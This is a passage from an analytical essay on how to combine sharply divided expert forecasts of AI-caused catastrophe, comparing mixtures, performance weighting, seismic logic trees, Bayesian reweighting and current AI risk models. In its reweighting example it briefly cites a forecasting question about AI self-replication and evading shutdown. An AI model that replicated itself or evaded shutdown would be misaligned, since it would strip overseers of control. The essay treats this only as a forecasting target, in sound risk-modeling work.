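A *mixture* makes the weights explicit. With equal weights, half of the simulated runs use the concerned camp's figures and half use the skeptics'. A chart of the results has one peak near 0.12% and another near 20%, so nobody will think that the experts agree on 10%. But the weights largely determine the average, which is 2.1% if the concerned camp has a tenth of the weight and 18% if it has nine tenths. FRI chose to recruit eleven people for each camp, so the equal numbers don't justify equal weights. The two peaks make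 no difference to a single decision that nobody can revisit, because a 50:50 mixture of 0.12% and 20% justifies the same bets as a flat 10.1%. They become useful when new evidence may favour one camp.

Another option is to carry the whole interval from 0.12% to 20% through the model instead of a single probability, which requires no weights. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that such methods represent uncertain beliefs cleanly but says that the computations can be demanding. A more serious objection is that an interval this wide is often no guide to a decision. Acting on the upper end leaves the decision to the most worried people, and acting on the lower end leaves it to the least worried. The ends also depend on whose forecasts are used and how they are summarized. With the 22 individual forecasts instead of the medians,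 the interval would run from 0.0001% to 55%.

### Test questions and earthquakes

A modeller could weight experts by their performance on test questions instead of choosing the weights by hand. The mathematician Roger Cooke formalised this approach in 1991, and *Scalable Delphi* (2026) lists it among the standard methods in high-stakes fields. In Cooke's method, experts answer questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. For each question they give a low, a middle and a high value, with a 5% chance, in their view, that the truth is below the low value and a 5% chance that it is above the high one. Over twenty questions, about one true answer should fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. Experts score well if their answers come close to this pattern and their ranges are narrow.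 Those who score badly may get no weight, and the analyst takes a weighted arithmetic average of the rest.

This works best when the test resembles the real question. For oil pipelines or volcanoes, the analyst can often find similar questions with known answers, but there are none for human extinction. The tournament's resolved questions would give conflicting results, since experts beat superforecasters on AI but not on climate technology. If a modeller counted only the AI questions, that choice would largely determine the result.

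Seismologists have more experience than most with rival expert models, because engineers have to build nuclear plants before anyone knows how strong the local earthquakes will be. They draw a *logic tree*, in which each fork is an open scientific question, such as how large an earthquake a certain fault can produce, and each branch is a possible answer with a weight. They then calculate the hazard along every path and report the spread as well as the average. The method avoids the mistake of averaging step by step if the modeller keeps related assumptions on the same path.

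The procedure for choosing the weights is probably the more useful part for AI. In the 1980s, two large American studies produced very different average hazards for the same nuclear sites. A committee set up to examine the problem concluded that the difference came largely from how the studies had handled their experts. Under the rules it published in 1997, some scientists act as proponents and argue for their own models. Others act as evaluators, who question the proponents, must set aside their own preferred models, and choose weights that represent the full range of defensible views. FRI's participants were all proponents in this sense, and nobody was an evaluator.

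*Graphical Representations of Consensus Belief* (2013) describes an idealised evaluator, the "supra-Bayesian", who updates on experts' opinions like any other data. The evaluator needs a prior and a view of how likely the experts were to say what they said. The second requirement matters for the 2023 camps because FRI picked both for the forecasts it expected from them. An evaluator who knows this learns almost nothing from their disagreement and has only their reasons to update on.

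Earthquake evaluators can also check rival models against records of many smaller earthquakes. Evaluators of AI risk would have far less to check against, so their own opinions would largely determine the result. The two camps might then argue over who should be an evaluator.

### Letting evidence move the weights

A modeller who can't justify the starting weights can at least update them as outcomes become known. Suppose that on the METR question about replication and shutdown evasion, a typical concerned participant gives a 25% chance of a yes and a typical skeptic gives 1%. Once the answer is known, the modeller multiplies each camp's weight by the probability it gave to that answer, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. If the camps started with equal weights, the concerned camp's share becomes 25 ÷ (25 + 1), or about 96%, after a yes, and 75 ÷ (75 + 99), or about 43%, after a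 no.

| Answer | Concerned camp's weight | Skeptics' weight | Average risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not yet known | 50% | 50% | 10.1% |
| Yes | 96% | 4% | 19.2% |
| No | 43% | 57% | 8.7% |

A yes would reduce the skeptics' weight to almost nothing, while a no would increase it only slightly, because the concerned camp also thought a no was more likely. For simplicity, the last column keeps each camp's forecast at its median. If a yes also led the skeptics to raise their forecast tenfold, the average would rise by only about 0.04 points, because they would have so little weight.

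Shifting the weights also corrects a mathematical defect of the plain average, which gives different results depending on whether the modeller averages before or after updating. Evidence that doubles the odds of catastrophe is slightly more probable on the concerned camp's view than on the skeptics', so the concerned camp's weight should rise from 50% to 54.5%. With the new weights, the average after updating is 18.3%, the same as when the modeller averages first.

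The 96% depends on strong assumptions, including that 25% and 1% fairly represent the camps. If Yael's 31.5% and Blake's 15% represented them instead, a yes would give the concerned camp only 68% of the weight.

The calculation also treats each camp's views as a package, so that anyone who was wrong about replication is probably wrong about catastrophe. That is doubtful, because someone could underestimate what AI will be able to do and still be right that people will control it. A more careful model would have four hypotheses, one for each pairing of a camp's view of AI's abilities with a camp's view of the danger. Suppose the modeller gives 40% to each of the two pairings that a camp actually holds and 10% to each of the two mixed ones. A yes then raises the weight on the concerned camp's view of the danger from 50% to 78%, rather than 96%. If the two subjects were unrelated, it would stay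 at 50%. The modeller has to judge how closely they are connected, and the tournament found no clear relationship between the accuracy of people's short-range forecasts and their views on long-run risk.

The method assumes that one of the hypotheses is true. If the real risk is 3% for reasons that neither camp has thought of, more evidence will change the weights without making either hypothesis correct.

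### How current AI risk models treat disagreement

SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, has published some of the most detailed models so far. They estimate the yearly damage from cyberattacks by multiplying the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. In the methodology Murray, Barrett and colleagues describe, each simulated run picks one expert at random, with equal chances, and uses that expert's estimates for every factor. This produces an equal-weight mixture of the experts' models. It also avoids the error that turned 10.1% into 5.8%, because it never multiplies one expert's estimate by another's.

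Murray and colleagues also warn against dividing a model too finely. If experts imagine different kinds of attack while estimating many narrow steps, their combined estimates may not describe any coherent attack. FRI's participants would have had the same problem, since they pictured very different disasters when they read the same question.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the method to nine kinds of attack. For one of these, ransomware aimed at small and medium-sized businesses, they recruited nine cybersecurity experts, who made estimates, discussed them in a workshop run by superforecasters, and then estimated again. The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers and the damage, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. The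 estimates of total risk were so skewed that their average lay above the middle half of the results.

An equal-weight mixture gives a rash outlier the same weight as a careful one, so the researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's, as they should if they recognised that others might know better. The correlation averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some experts evidently didn't know, or didn't care, that they were outliers.

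For the other eight attacks, the team used language models in place of human experts. On the ransomware model, where the team could compare the two, the simulated experts disagreed less with each other than the human experts did and gave much lower estimates of the total risk. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

Simulated experts would be a particularly bad way to deal with two camps. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* reports that when language models were asked for the probability of existential catastrophe, their average answer was 10.2%, and their answers varied only a fifth as much as those of the human researchers. A modeller who relied on them would get almost the same figure as the plain average of FRI's medians and might never discover the dispute.

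Other projects survey a large panel. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts how likely different levels of harm were over five years under two scenarios, including one in which governments and organisations take practical, cost-effective measures. Using two scenarios separates disagreement about the danger from disagreement about how people will respond, which FRI's single forecast of catastrophe combined. But an average for each scenario wouldn't show whether the experts' answers were spread evenly or divided into two groups.

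*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports an emerging consensus, from a workshop with 22 experts, that modellers should keep several models. It suggests weighting each model by how well it has predicted, as weather forecasters do. But nobody has any results for AI catastrophes to score the models against, whereas weather forecasters get new results every day. The participants also thought that many current models may give only a lower bound on the risk, because they cover a few of a vast number of scenarios.

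Jackson and colleagues add that even when models produce different estimates of a risk, the same measures may reduce it most in each model, and that this may matter more for decisions. FRI's camps would not always agree on which measures those are. A theoretical solution to alignment would have greatly reassured the concerned camp but not the median skeptic, so the two camps would rank spending on alignment research very differently.

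### One decision that depends on the camp and one that doesn't

To turn probabilities into decisions, a modeller has to estimate how bad the catastrophe would be. Suppose it would kill 8 billion people, and that preventing a death is worth $1 million, well below the figure rich countries normally use. The loss is then $8,000 trillion, not counting people who might have lived later.

Two measures with invented costs and effects serve as an example. Independent testing of powerful AI costs $50 billion in total and removes 1% of whatever risk there is. A long halt to AI development costs $100 trillion, roughly a year of world output, and removes 20% of the risk. The benefit of each measure is the risk, times the share it removes, times $8,000 trillion.

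| Figure for the risk | Benefit of testing | Benefit of the halt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.12% (skeptics) | $96 billion | $1.9 trillion |
| 1.7% (geometric mean) | $1.4 trillion | $27 trillion |
| 5.8% (average of each step) | $4.6 trillion | $93 trillion |
| 10.1% (average of results) | $8 trillion | $161 trillion |
| 20% (concerned) | $16 trillion | $320 trillion |

Testing is worth its cost on every line, so the modeller can recommend it without taking sides or choosing a pooling rule. A few individuals would still object, since the skeptic who puts the risk at one in a million would value testing at only $80 million.

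The halt is worthwhile by the concerned camp's estimates but not by the skeptics', and the combined answer depends on how the modeller pools them. The halt is worthwhile if the modeller averages the two camps' final results, but not if the modeller takes their geometric mean. It also isn't worthwhile if the modeller carelessly averages the camps' estimates for each step before combining the steps, even though neither camp has changed its opinion.

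The halt is worthwhile if the risk in the mixture is above 6.25%, which happens when the concerned camp gets more than about 31% of the weight. People who can't agree on an exact weight may still agree on whether it is above 31%.

A modeller can use the same threshold to judge whether evidence is worth waiting for. One who starts with equal weights would favour the halt, and would still favour it if the answer on replication were no, because the concerned camp would keep 43% of the weight. That modeller would have no reason to wait for the answer, however much it changed the forecasts. A modeller who starts with 35% on the concerned camp would also favour the halt at first, but a no would lower that weight to 29% and reverse the decision.

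The value placed on the future can matter as much as the probability. If counting the lives of later generations made the loss about 52 times larger, the halt would be worth its cost even at the skeptics' probability of 0.12%. Two people who argue about a halt may therefore share a forecast but disagree about what humanity's future is worth, or about what a halt would cost and achieve.
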